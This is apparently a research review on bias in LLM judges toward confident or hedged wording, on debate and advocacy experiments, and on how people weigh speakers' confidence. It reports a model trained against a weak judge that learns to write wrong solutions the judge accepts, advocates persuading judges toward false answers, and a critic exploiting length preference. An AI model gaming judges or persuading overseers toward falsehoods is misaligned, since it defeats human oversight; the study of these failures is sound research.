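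The number of questions also rose from five to 320 when the templates were repaired, so the comparison can't prove that bad templates caused all of the pilot's penalty. It does show how easily a penalty for clumsy writing can be mistaken for a bias against hedging. EMBER also has some clumsy writing, such as a sample answer stating that five seconds "is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a judge might reasonably mark down for its English. Such wording could also explain why judges penalize assertive phrases at all.

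A stronger judge can't explain why the penalty vanished, because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, which lost 19 points on EMBER. A better explanation is that the hedges differ, since "Probably Paris" still commits to Paris, while "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but Paris" partly withdraws the answer.

People coped better with the EMBER hedges. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave 100 of the answers, with their references, to nine annotators, three for each tone. The annotators' accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and assertive answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as GPT-4o's, but with 100 answers and different people in each group, it could have missed one as small as Llama-3-70B's. The annotators also had the references, so the result is weak evidence about people who have to decide for themselves whom to believe.

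### Choosing between two answers

For pairwise judging, EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a subtly wrong one. Each answer comes in all three tones, which makes nine combinations per pair. The judges had no reference answer, and the prompt did not let them declare a tie. Lee, Hwang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4o chose the right answer in the following percentages of cases.

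| Right answer | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer assertive | Wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Assertive | 90.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| Hedged | 88.3 | 90.3 | 93.1 |

The order is the same as before. A hedge somewhat reduced support for the answer that contained it, and an assertive phrase reduced support roughly half as much. Accuracy hardly changed when both answers had the same tone. The pattern was far stronger for Llama-3-8B, which picked the right answer in 77.0% of plain pairs but in only 46.8%, slightly below chance, when the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one was plain.

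In another test, hedges reversed a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but its hedged answers won only 22.8%. The drop was 36 points, whereas the same judge lost only 16.5 points in the benchmark itself when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one plain. In the benchmark, exactly one answer in each pair was right, while in the ranking test both could be right, or neither. A judge that finds no difference in correctness and still has to choose may choose based on tone.

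Datta and Baitalik tested this idea directly. They showed GPT-4o-mini the reference and two answers, asked which was more correct, and allowed a tie.

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, direct answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When only one answer was correct, tone had almost no effect, and the wrong but direct answer won only 2 of 1,280 comparisons. When both were correct, tone decided nearly every case. The judge had accepted the hedged answers when it graded them one at a time, so it was not treating them as false. It could also declare ties, and did so for most pairs in which both answers were wrong. Datta and Baitalik suggest that a direct answer may seem the better match because it looks more like the short reference.

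They call the direct answers assertive, but these answers are plain statements with no added phrase of certainty, like the plain answers in EMBER. The 1,276 wins therefore show that a hedged answer loses to a plain one when the two are otherwise equal, but not whether an answer with "I am certain" would beat a plain statement.

A judge that breaks ties by tone can strongly favor one of two equally accurate systems. Suppose each system answers 80% of questions correctly, independently of the other, and one of them hedges every answer. Both are right on 64% of the questions, only the direct system on 16%, only the hedging system on 16%, and neither on 4%. If the judge breaks ties in favor of the direct answer, the direct system wins about 80% of the comparisons and the hedging system wins 16%.

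Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared how assertive wording affects side-by-side comparisons and separate grades. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the set of open questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive tone. Averaged over four open models, the preference flipped in 35.5% of cases when the judge compared the two answers side by side, but the preference implied by the scores flipped in only 9.0% when the judge graded each answer on its own from 1 to 7.

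Nobody had established which of the MT-Bench answers was better, so a flip was not necessarily an error. The model that rewrote the answers may also have improved some of them. But a real improvement should also have raised the separate grades, and these seldom changed enough to reorder the answers.

Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, which a program could check. The judges were asked to compare only how well the answers followed those instructions, and they could declare a tie. They did so in 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs. When they graded the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs.

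### Judging without an answer key

Tone could matter more when a judge has no reference and has to rely on its own knowledge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The assertiveness test has 351 pairs of answers to ordinary user requests, and people had labeled the better answer in each pair. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing assertive wording from the better one and adding it to the worse one.

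The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

$$\mathrm{BSR}=\frac{\text{verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts right before}}.$$

A judge's rate is the share of its initially correct verdicts that change when an answer is reworded. If a judge gets 300 pairs right at first and 30 of these verdicts then change, its rate is 10%. The rate excludes verdicts that were wrong from the start, so a judge with little knowledge does not automatically look biased. When the rewording changes an answer's assertiveness, the rates differ greatly between kinds of judge.

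| Kind of judge | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (7) | 5.9% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 11.6% | 35.3% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) |
| Models fine-tuned to judge (4) | 26.3% (JudgeLM-7B) | 44.7% | 68.4% (Prometheus-7B) |
| Reward models (7) | 6.3% (Skywork-V2-Llama) | 20.6% | 28.1% (GRM-Llama3) |

The models fine-tuned for judging did worst. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor guide to robustness. Selene-1-Mini, a fine-tuned judge, got 80.1% of the original pairs right but reversed 43.8% of those verdicts. Two reward models with accuracies of 84% and 86% reversed 20.7% and 6.3% of theirs, respectively.

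Verdicts can also change without bias. A judge that tossed a coin each time would have a bias sensitivity rate of 50%. JudgeLM-7B's original accuracy was 53%, close to guessing, so its rate of 26.3% is weak evidence of how it responds to tone. Changes from wrong to right help to show how much is noise, because the assertive wording always favours the worse answer and can't easily explain them. Over all twelve biases together, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so bias clearly affected its verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 and 291, so much of its apparent sensitivity may come from unstable verdicts or from side effects of the rewriting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) addresses this by counting only the changed verdicts beyond those expected by chance.

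Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on factual questions in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They took 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each false answer to sound completely certain and each true answer to sound more tentative. For example, one false answer was that it is "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. The judges had no reference answer and could not declare a tie.

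Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer in 99.0% of cases, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, did so in 92.4% and 92.8%. Tone caused at most the remaining errors, but its actual share is unknown because Yin and colleagues report no accuracy for the original pairs. Perhaps the open models would have missed 7% anyway. The rewriting was also not always thorough. In the pair about hair and nails, the supposedly hedged answer contains no hedge.

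Fabricated citations lowered accuracy much more. In a parallel test on TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues used false answers that cited invented studies and institutions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy was 78.8% (106 errors instead of 5), gpt-oss-120b's was 71.2%, and Gemma's was 51.0%, barely better than guessing. The citations may not explain the whole drop, because some of the true answers in this test were also hesitant. One denies a link between vaccination and autism but adds "not totally sure though". A citation also claims that evidence exists, and a judge that cannot look up the source has some reason to take that claim into account. In that respect, a citation is closer to an argument than to a phrase like "undoubtedly".

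JudgeBiasBench found the opposite. All seven general-purpose models were less sensitive to added citations than to assertive wording. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 3.1% for citations and 5.9% for assertive wording. The difference may be due to the test material. Many people believe the false answers often used in TruthfulQA, so an invented study can make them quite plausible. A citation may do less to help a poor answer to an ordinary request.

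### Warnings, second looks and retraining

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge about the bias. Yin and colleagues warned the judge that confident language can hide falsehoods and that an answer should not be marked down for expressing doubt. They also tried having the judge check its own verdict for signs of bias and then decide again. Both remedies roughly halved the open models' errors on the confidence test.

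| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Review of own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Claude's gain was two answers out of 500, which could be luck. A small critic model that other researchers had trained to detect four different biases made both open judges slightly worse.

The warning worked better than the review against false citations, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors compared with 28. In a typical failure, Claude's review identified the citation as fabricated but still called the verdict unbiased because the false answer was relevant to the question. A warning has the advantage of coming before the judge has a verdict to justify.

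Neither approach is reliable in general. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried giving Llama-3-70B a one-sentence warning and, separately, telling it to reason step by step before answering. On pairs with a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one, the loss shrank from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and to 7.7 with reasoning. When the same judge graded single answers against a reference, the loss on GPT-4's correct answers grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and to 13.6 with reasoning. Reasoning step by step may have given the judge more opportunity to find fault with a hedge.

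Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also found that reasoning can backfire. They had five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare two summaries of the same document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither should have been clearly better. To test assertive phrasing, they made one summary sound more certain without changing its facts, and measured how much the share of verdicts in its favour rose.

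With a simple request for a verdict, the share rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the judges first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it rose by 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues think criteria such as fluency let the judges justify rewarding a confident tone. The rise was only 0 to 2 points under a third procedure, which made the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, before scoring. The judge could not change the notes afterwards and had to base its scores on them alone.

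Locking the evidence first also led the judges to declare more ties. When they compared paraphrases without any added cue, they never declared a tie under the simple prompt, even though it offered the option, but they declared one in 82% to 94% of cases when they locked their notes first. Two people independently checked 100 of these pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a tie was the right answer for most pairs. Still, a judge that declared every pair a tie would also show no effect of tone. The procedure is useful only if the judge can still detect real differences, and a test with near-identical summaries can't show that. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smallest of these shifts may not mean much.

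Retraining goes further than prompting. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write flawed answers that prominently displayed one of the biased features, then trained judges to prefer better answers over them. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average bias sensitivity rate across all twelve biases from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples lowered it to 20.7%, so more than a third of the reduction came from learning to judge in general. For a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate was 9.3% with the examples and 31.2% with ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues give no separate result for assertiveness after training.

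Training with the special examples lowered the Qwen judge's agreement with the labels on two general tests of judging. Compared with the version trained without them, agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.8% to 59.3% on RM-Bench. Adding more special examples lowered agreement further. With as many special pairs as ordinary ones, agreement on a third test, RMB, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

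The results also suggest that the judges learned to penalize the biased features instead of ignoring them. The retrained Qwen judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the rewritten ones, and the Llama reward model was right on 77.2% and 83.7%. If the judges ignored style, the rewriting should have made little difference. But the worse answer has the showy style in almost all of the training and test data, so a judge can score well by marking that style down. Such a judge would also mark down a correct answer that sounds certain.

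The test by Yin and colleagues has the same gap. The assertive answer is always false, so a judge that always picked the more tentative answer would get a perfect score. EMBER can reveal this overcorrection because it also has pairs in which the right answer is assertive and the wrong one is hedged. With the warning, Llama-3-70B got 91.9% of those right, compared with 88.3% of plain pairs, so that warning, at least, did not bias the judge against confident answers.

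### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement between these experiments depends on whether the judge had a difference in content to find. Stronger judges resist tone well when one answer is wrong. In EMBER's pairs, hedging the right answer lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 30 points and GPT-4o's by only 5. In JudgeBiasBench, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed about a third of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one in seventeen. But stronger judges were not consistently more resistant on the MT-Bench pairs, which had no answer key marking one answer as correct. There, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its preference more often than the 3-billion one (42.5% against 33.3%), while the larger Qwen model did so less often than the smaller one (25.5% against 41.0%).

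A reference answer helps a judge see differences in content. With one, GPT-4o-mini almost never chose a wrong direct answer over a correct hedged one. Without one, GPT-4o preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged correct one in 11.7% of EMBER's pairs, up from 6.7% when both were plain. But a reference can't show which of two correct answers is better. It also did not stop judges from penalizing hedged answers in EMBER's grading task, where some of the hedges came close to a refusal.

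Forbidding ties makes the effect of wording on verdicts worse, and this probably explains part of the dramatic result in EMBER's ranking test. Allowing ties is not enough, because several judges that could have declared a tie hardly ever did. The evidence-first procedure of Tapwal and colleagues led judges to declare ties more often by changing the order of their work while leaving the options the same.

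If researchers rewrite only one answer, they know which change moved the verdict. Zhou and colleagues and Yin and colleagues made the bad answer more assertive and the good one less so at the same time, so their results don't separate a reward for certainty from a penalty for doubt. In EMBER, changing both answers did not have the largest effect. Llama-3-8B chose a hedged right answer in 46.8% of cases when the wrong answer was plain and in 52.2% when it was assertive, so the assertive phrase made the judge less likely to choose the wrong answer. Studies that rewrote the whole sentence to sound certain may have got a different reaction from EMBER, which inserted a stock phrase, but no experiment has compared the two methods on the same answers.

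### Long answers without a checkable truth

Minimal pairs work best with short factual answers, where it is easy to see that the content has stayed the same. With long answers, it is often unclear what "the same content" would mean. Deleting "may" from "this medicine may cause drowsiness" changes the claim as well as the tone, and a doctor could accept one version and object to the other. If a judge changes its verdict after such an edit, researchers can't tell whether it made a mistake without first deciding how certain the advice should be.

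A long answer can also be confident in some places and doubtful in others. Its hedges should be on the uncertain claims, but a bad answer may hedge a well-known fact and assert a guess. An experiment that puts "I'm not sure, but" in front of the whole text doesn't test the effect of where the hedges are placed, which is probably what matters most to a reader.

JudgeBiasBench comes closest to realistic requests, but its method of construction removes many of the hard cases. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers again, and Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini's choice still matched the human label. This left 351 of the original 500 pairs. The check removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, but it also tends to remove pairs of nearly equal quality and pairs in which the assertive wording swayed Gemini itself. In one pair that they show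 as a successful rewrite, the request is "2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice and the worse one asserts that the result is undoubtedly 666, so a judge hardly needs to weigh tone to choose between them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that judges rely more on superficial cues when quality is a matter of taste. In *The Silent Judge*, Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani attached labels to answers giving their supposed source or date, without changing the answers themselves. The labels shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash more for creative writing than for long explanatory answers, and the judges almost never mentioned the labels when justifying their choices. Because the study tested labels rather than hedges, it makes a larger effect of tone on open-ended work plausible but does not measure it. To measure that effect, researchers would need to take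 long answers in which experts had checked every claim, move the hedges from the doubtful claims to the sound ones, and see whether the verdicts changed.

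## Experiments in which an advocate argues for a false answer

A rewording experiment changes an answer's tone but not its argument, whereas an advocate supplies both. A language model that has to defend the false claim that sharks can't get cancer will sound certain, but it will also give a reason, such as that sharks have a unique immune system. If the judge then picks the false answer, the experiment can't separate the effects of the reason, the emotional force and the confident tone. These experiments therefore don't measure wording bias, but they are closer to ordinary use, because wrong answers usually come with an explanation.

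Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, inserted stock appeals into wrong solutions, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had approved the solution. Judges scored these solutions up to 8% higher than the same solutions without the appeals. A full advocate can go further and argue for the particular answer.

### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, took their questions from TruthfulQA. One copy of a model received the true answer and explained it neutrally. Another received a false answer and defended it in emotional language, expressing no doubt. Neither saw the other's text. A third copy read both texts in random order, chose the answer it thought correct, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters,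 with word limits from 30 to 300.

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

$$\text{CW-POR}=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The weight $c_i$ is the judge's rating divided by 5, times the higher of the two probabilities the judge gives to "Answer A" and "Answer B". Suppose a judge returns four verdicts.

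| Verdict | Rating | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Right | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

One verdict in four is wrong, so the plain override rate is 25%. The weighted rate is 0.90/2.70, or 33%. If the judge had given each of the three right verdicts a weight of 0.90, the weighted rate would be 0.90/3.60, or 25%. If it had given each of them 0.30, the weighted rate would be 50%. Only the judge's confidence in its right verdicts differs between these three cases. The weighted rate exceeds the plain one exactly when the judge is more confident, on average, in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones, so comparing the two rates gives a crude test of discrimination.

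The weighted rate doesn't measure calibration. Halving every weight leaves it unchanged, so a judge that is right 75% of the time gets the same rate whether it always gives full confidence or the minimum. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, does distinguish between levels of confidence. For this judge, it is 0.25 if its confidence is always 100% and about 0.19 if its confidence is always 75%.

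The weighted rate is also improper, because it rewards extreme reports of confidence. Each further verdict moves the expected rate towards that verdict's chance of being wrong, and a larger weight moves it further. A judge with a rate of 25% can therefore lower it most by reporting full confidence in any verdict with less than a 25% chance of being wrong, and as little confidence as possible in any verdict with a higher chance.

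For most models, the weighted rate was lowest with limits of 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter texts give the judge too little to work with and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. The probabilities were usually higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The written ratings were less reliable, and Phi-4, one of the two largest models, rated its confidence fairly high even when it was wrong.

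The experiment had no condition in which a neutral writer explained the false answer. A small model may already have learned some of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so we can't tell from the results how many errors the advocate caused. The contest was also uneven, because the side with the true answer had instructions not to persuade.

### Persuasive tactics in a two-sided debate

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The judge is often a less capable model or a person without expert knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable systems, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

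In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive tactics still work when an opponent can answer. For their main result, 369 human judges each read one debate about a detective story they had not read. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, each in three speeches that could use only facts from the story.

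In 64 of the 68 debates, one side also used one of four tactics: returning repeatedly to its opening evidence (anchoring), arguing with a logical fallacy, describing ordinary facts in legal or forensic jargon, or lengthening its speeches with an extra supporting reason. That side argued for the true accusation in half of these debates and for the false one in the other half.

People sided with the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a tactic, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The main effect is half of this difference, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the tactic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. When neither side used a tactic, 70.8% of 72 people chose the first speaker, so the tactics appeared to help only the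 second speaker.

Liu and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the judges' confidence and their accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, but this does not make high confidence a sign of error, because judges overall were right only about 52% of the time. More confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the tactic, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

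The debates were also unusually hard. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had most suspected. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six LLM judges moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away from it.

Two of those six judges, both newer models, reacted differently to the tactics. In two of the four stories, GPT-5.4 identified the culprit when neither side used a tactic, but it switched to the innocent suspect in all 16 versions in which that suspect's accuser used one. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 2 of the 32 manipulated versions of the same stories. These figures are not general rates, because the set excludes debates that changed no judge's verdict.

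This study measures the effect of adding a tactic to a debate. No group judged the cases without a debate, so the study doesn't show whether debate itself makes judges more or less accurate.

### Debates that helped the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, using difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Unlike the debaters, the judge could not read the story, but a program marked quotations as verified when they matched the text. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could see the model's answers to questions.

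| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by generating many versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made LLM judges more accurate in debates, where the advocate defending the true answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. It made them less accurate in consultancy, where the lone advocate gained more when defending the false answer.

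Those models date from early 2024, and results with newer models are less uniform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers judges gave before and after reading a debate.

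| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human judges had the most room to improve, partly because about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Even after a debate, they were less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma.

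### An opponent, evidence and a capable judge

Judges usually do better when they hear a second side than when they hear a lone advocate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, hearing a lone advocate did not help people, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the solver defend its work. In those three pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the programming problems, adding a second solver that defended its own solution did not provide the same help.

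An opponent can be useful without a long exchange. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement, the results hardly changed. The critic had already read the solution, so its opening was itself a reply. But the LLM judges in Khan and colleagues' study did best after one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater had seen the other's argument. The lack of rebuttals therefore probably wasn't the only reason the contest in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment was difficult. The tactics in the detective debates also worked despite rebuttals.

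An opponent matters more when a model trains against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained to expose errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers. In this study, a rebuttal round did help when the judge was even weaker.

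The critic can also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without word limits, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critiques to 150 words.

The results also vary with the judge's access to evidence. Khan and colleagues' LLM judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote the story. It was most accurate when they could only quote, since free argument gave the debater with the false answer more opportunity to mislead. The judges of the detective debates had no text to consult, and the judges of TruthfulQA answers had only the two explanations and their own knowledge.

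A judge may fail to use the information it needs even when all of it is visible. Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the full problem and the proposed solution, then reviewed the judges' written reasoning. The judges that benefited from a critic nearly always checked the solution for themselves. One judge that did not benefit, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it was given only the solver's argument, but in 31% when it was also given a critic's. It tended to summarize the disagreement instead of resolving it.

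A judge must therefore be capable enough to test an argument. Gemma, by far the weakest LLM judge in the table above, ended up guessing. But a judge that already knows the answer has little to learn, and Elasky and colleagues found a benefit only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With five pairings, this rule is plausible but not established. General ability also does not explain every result, since Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o started at almost the same accuracy, but only Sonnet's fell noticeably after the debates.

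These conditions may also affect whether a judge's confidence predicts accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' debates with verified quotations, discarding human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues found a weaker relation. Their human judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. In the detective debates, the evidence often pointed to an innocent person, so the clues that misled people may also have made them confident.

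When Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to people and to GPT-4-Turbo, the people were underconfident and the model was overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes assigned a probability of more than 98% to one answer and then, when the two answers swapped places, more than 98% to the other.

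## How people weigh a speaker's confidence against accuracy

The people who judged the debates had to choose between two accounts that they often could not check. Psychologists have studied the same problem with financial advisers, witnesses and partners in a shared task, asking how much weight listeners give to a speaker's confidence and how much to the speaker's record. The answer matters for LLM judges because people read their verdicts. It also matters because human preferences often serve as the ground truth for those verdicts, so if people favour a confident tone, the labels will reflect that preference.

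### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Under the confidence heuristic, listeners take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. This works when people sound confident mainly because they know the subject. A confident tone or a hedge is useful evidence only if informed and uninformed speakers use it at different rates.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, trace the rule to Thomas and McFadyen, who showed mathematically that it lets people exchange information efficiently when they want the same outcome. The rule doesn't apply to every conversation. A used-car dealer may be sure a car will last another five years, but the buyer knows the dealer wants to sell it.

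Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, independently arrived at the same term and tested whether people follow the rule when it misleads them. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving more extreme probabilities. An early announcement of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that there were 24 stocks and that both advisers predicted the same number of them correctly. Two thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

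The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the advisers' confidence also affected the students' estimates of how many predictions the advisers had got right. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the other adviser would probably have done better. Sah, Moore and MacCoun draw a more charitable explanation from Keren and Teigen, which is that an extreme forecast separates the options more clearly when the outcome is yes or no, and people may simply like clear guidance.

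The students in such studies had little reason to care whether they chose well. Pulford and colleagues paid people for good decisions and tested whether knowledge leads to confidence and confidence to persuasion. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a computer-made likeness close to the target's face, while the other had one that didn't closely resemble any of the nine. They could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other the likenesses. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the target, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The later experiments replaced the faces with two simple shapes, and the partners had to say which was closer in size to a third.

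| Experiment | Both chose the target | Both chose the same wrong option | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (28 pairs) | 60.9% | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Shapes (41 pairs) | 85.8% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Shapes, in person or by text (39 pairs) | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, but discussion clearly helped the better-informed partner prevail. In a pilot study without discussion, people with strong evidence chose the target shape 90.5% of the time and people with weak evidence 53%. Two partners who never spoke would both have chosen it in about 48% of trials, and discussion raised the figure to 86%. For the faces, the same calculation gives about 5% without discussion, compared with 61% with it.

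It is less clear that confident wording was responsible. Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence, which affected people's confidence but also anything else that well-informed people do differently, such as answering sooner. In the third experiment, the partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. Suggesting an answer first was also associated with getting one's way when the evidence was weak. Partners who communicated by instant message seldom discussed their confidence explicitly, yet they coordinated about as well as those who sat face to face. People can evidently recognise knowledge from a few typed words, but they may rely on promptness as much as on phrases like "I'm sure". Promptness is no guide to a language model's knowledge if the model answers just as quickly when it is guessing.

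### When listeners learn the speaker's record

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a court transcript, which varied whether a witness was certain and whether the witness made a mistake about the time of a theft. Students found the certain witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but favored the hesitant one after learning that both had been wrong about what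 they were doing earlier that day.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that people presume confidence is justified until they have evidence of how well it has matched the speaker's accuracy. In a later experiment, reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney and colleagues, 2011), people could not use accuracy to choose between two witnesses. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes the experiment in detail. Both witnesses saw somebody hit a ball through a window. The first said they knew that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler hit it. The second said they knew that it was sunny and that Kenny hit the ball, but thought the ball was "maybe" blue. Adults and children aged five and six mostly believed the first witness, who was certain throughout.

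The participants then learned that it had indeed been sunny but that the ball was white. Each witness had been right once and wrong once, but the first had been certain both times, while the second had been certain only when she was right. The second witness's certainty about Kenny was therefore better evidence than the first's certainty about Tyler. Adults switched to believing the second witness, unless they had to do another task at the same time. The children did not switch.

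Psychologists call the second witness better calibrated. In the terms used for an LLM judge's probabilities, her main advantage is discrimination, because her confidence separates her true statements from her false ones. Adults were willing to infer calibration or discrimination from only two statements, which are far too few to measure either.

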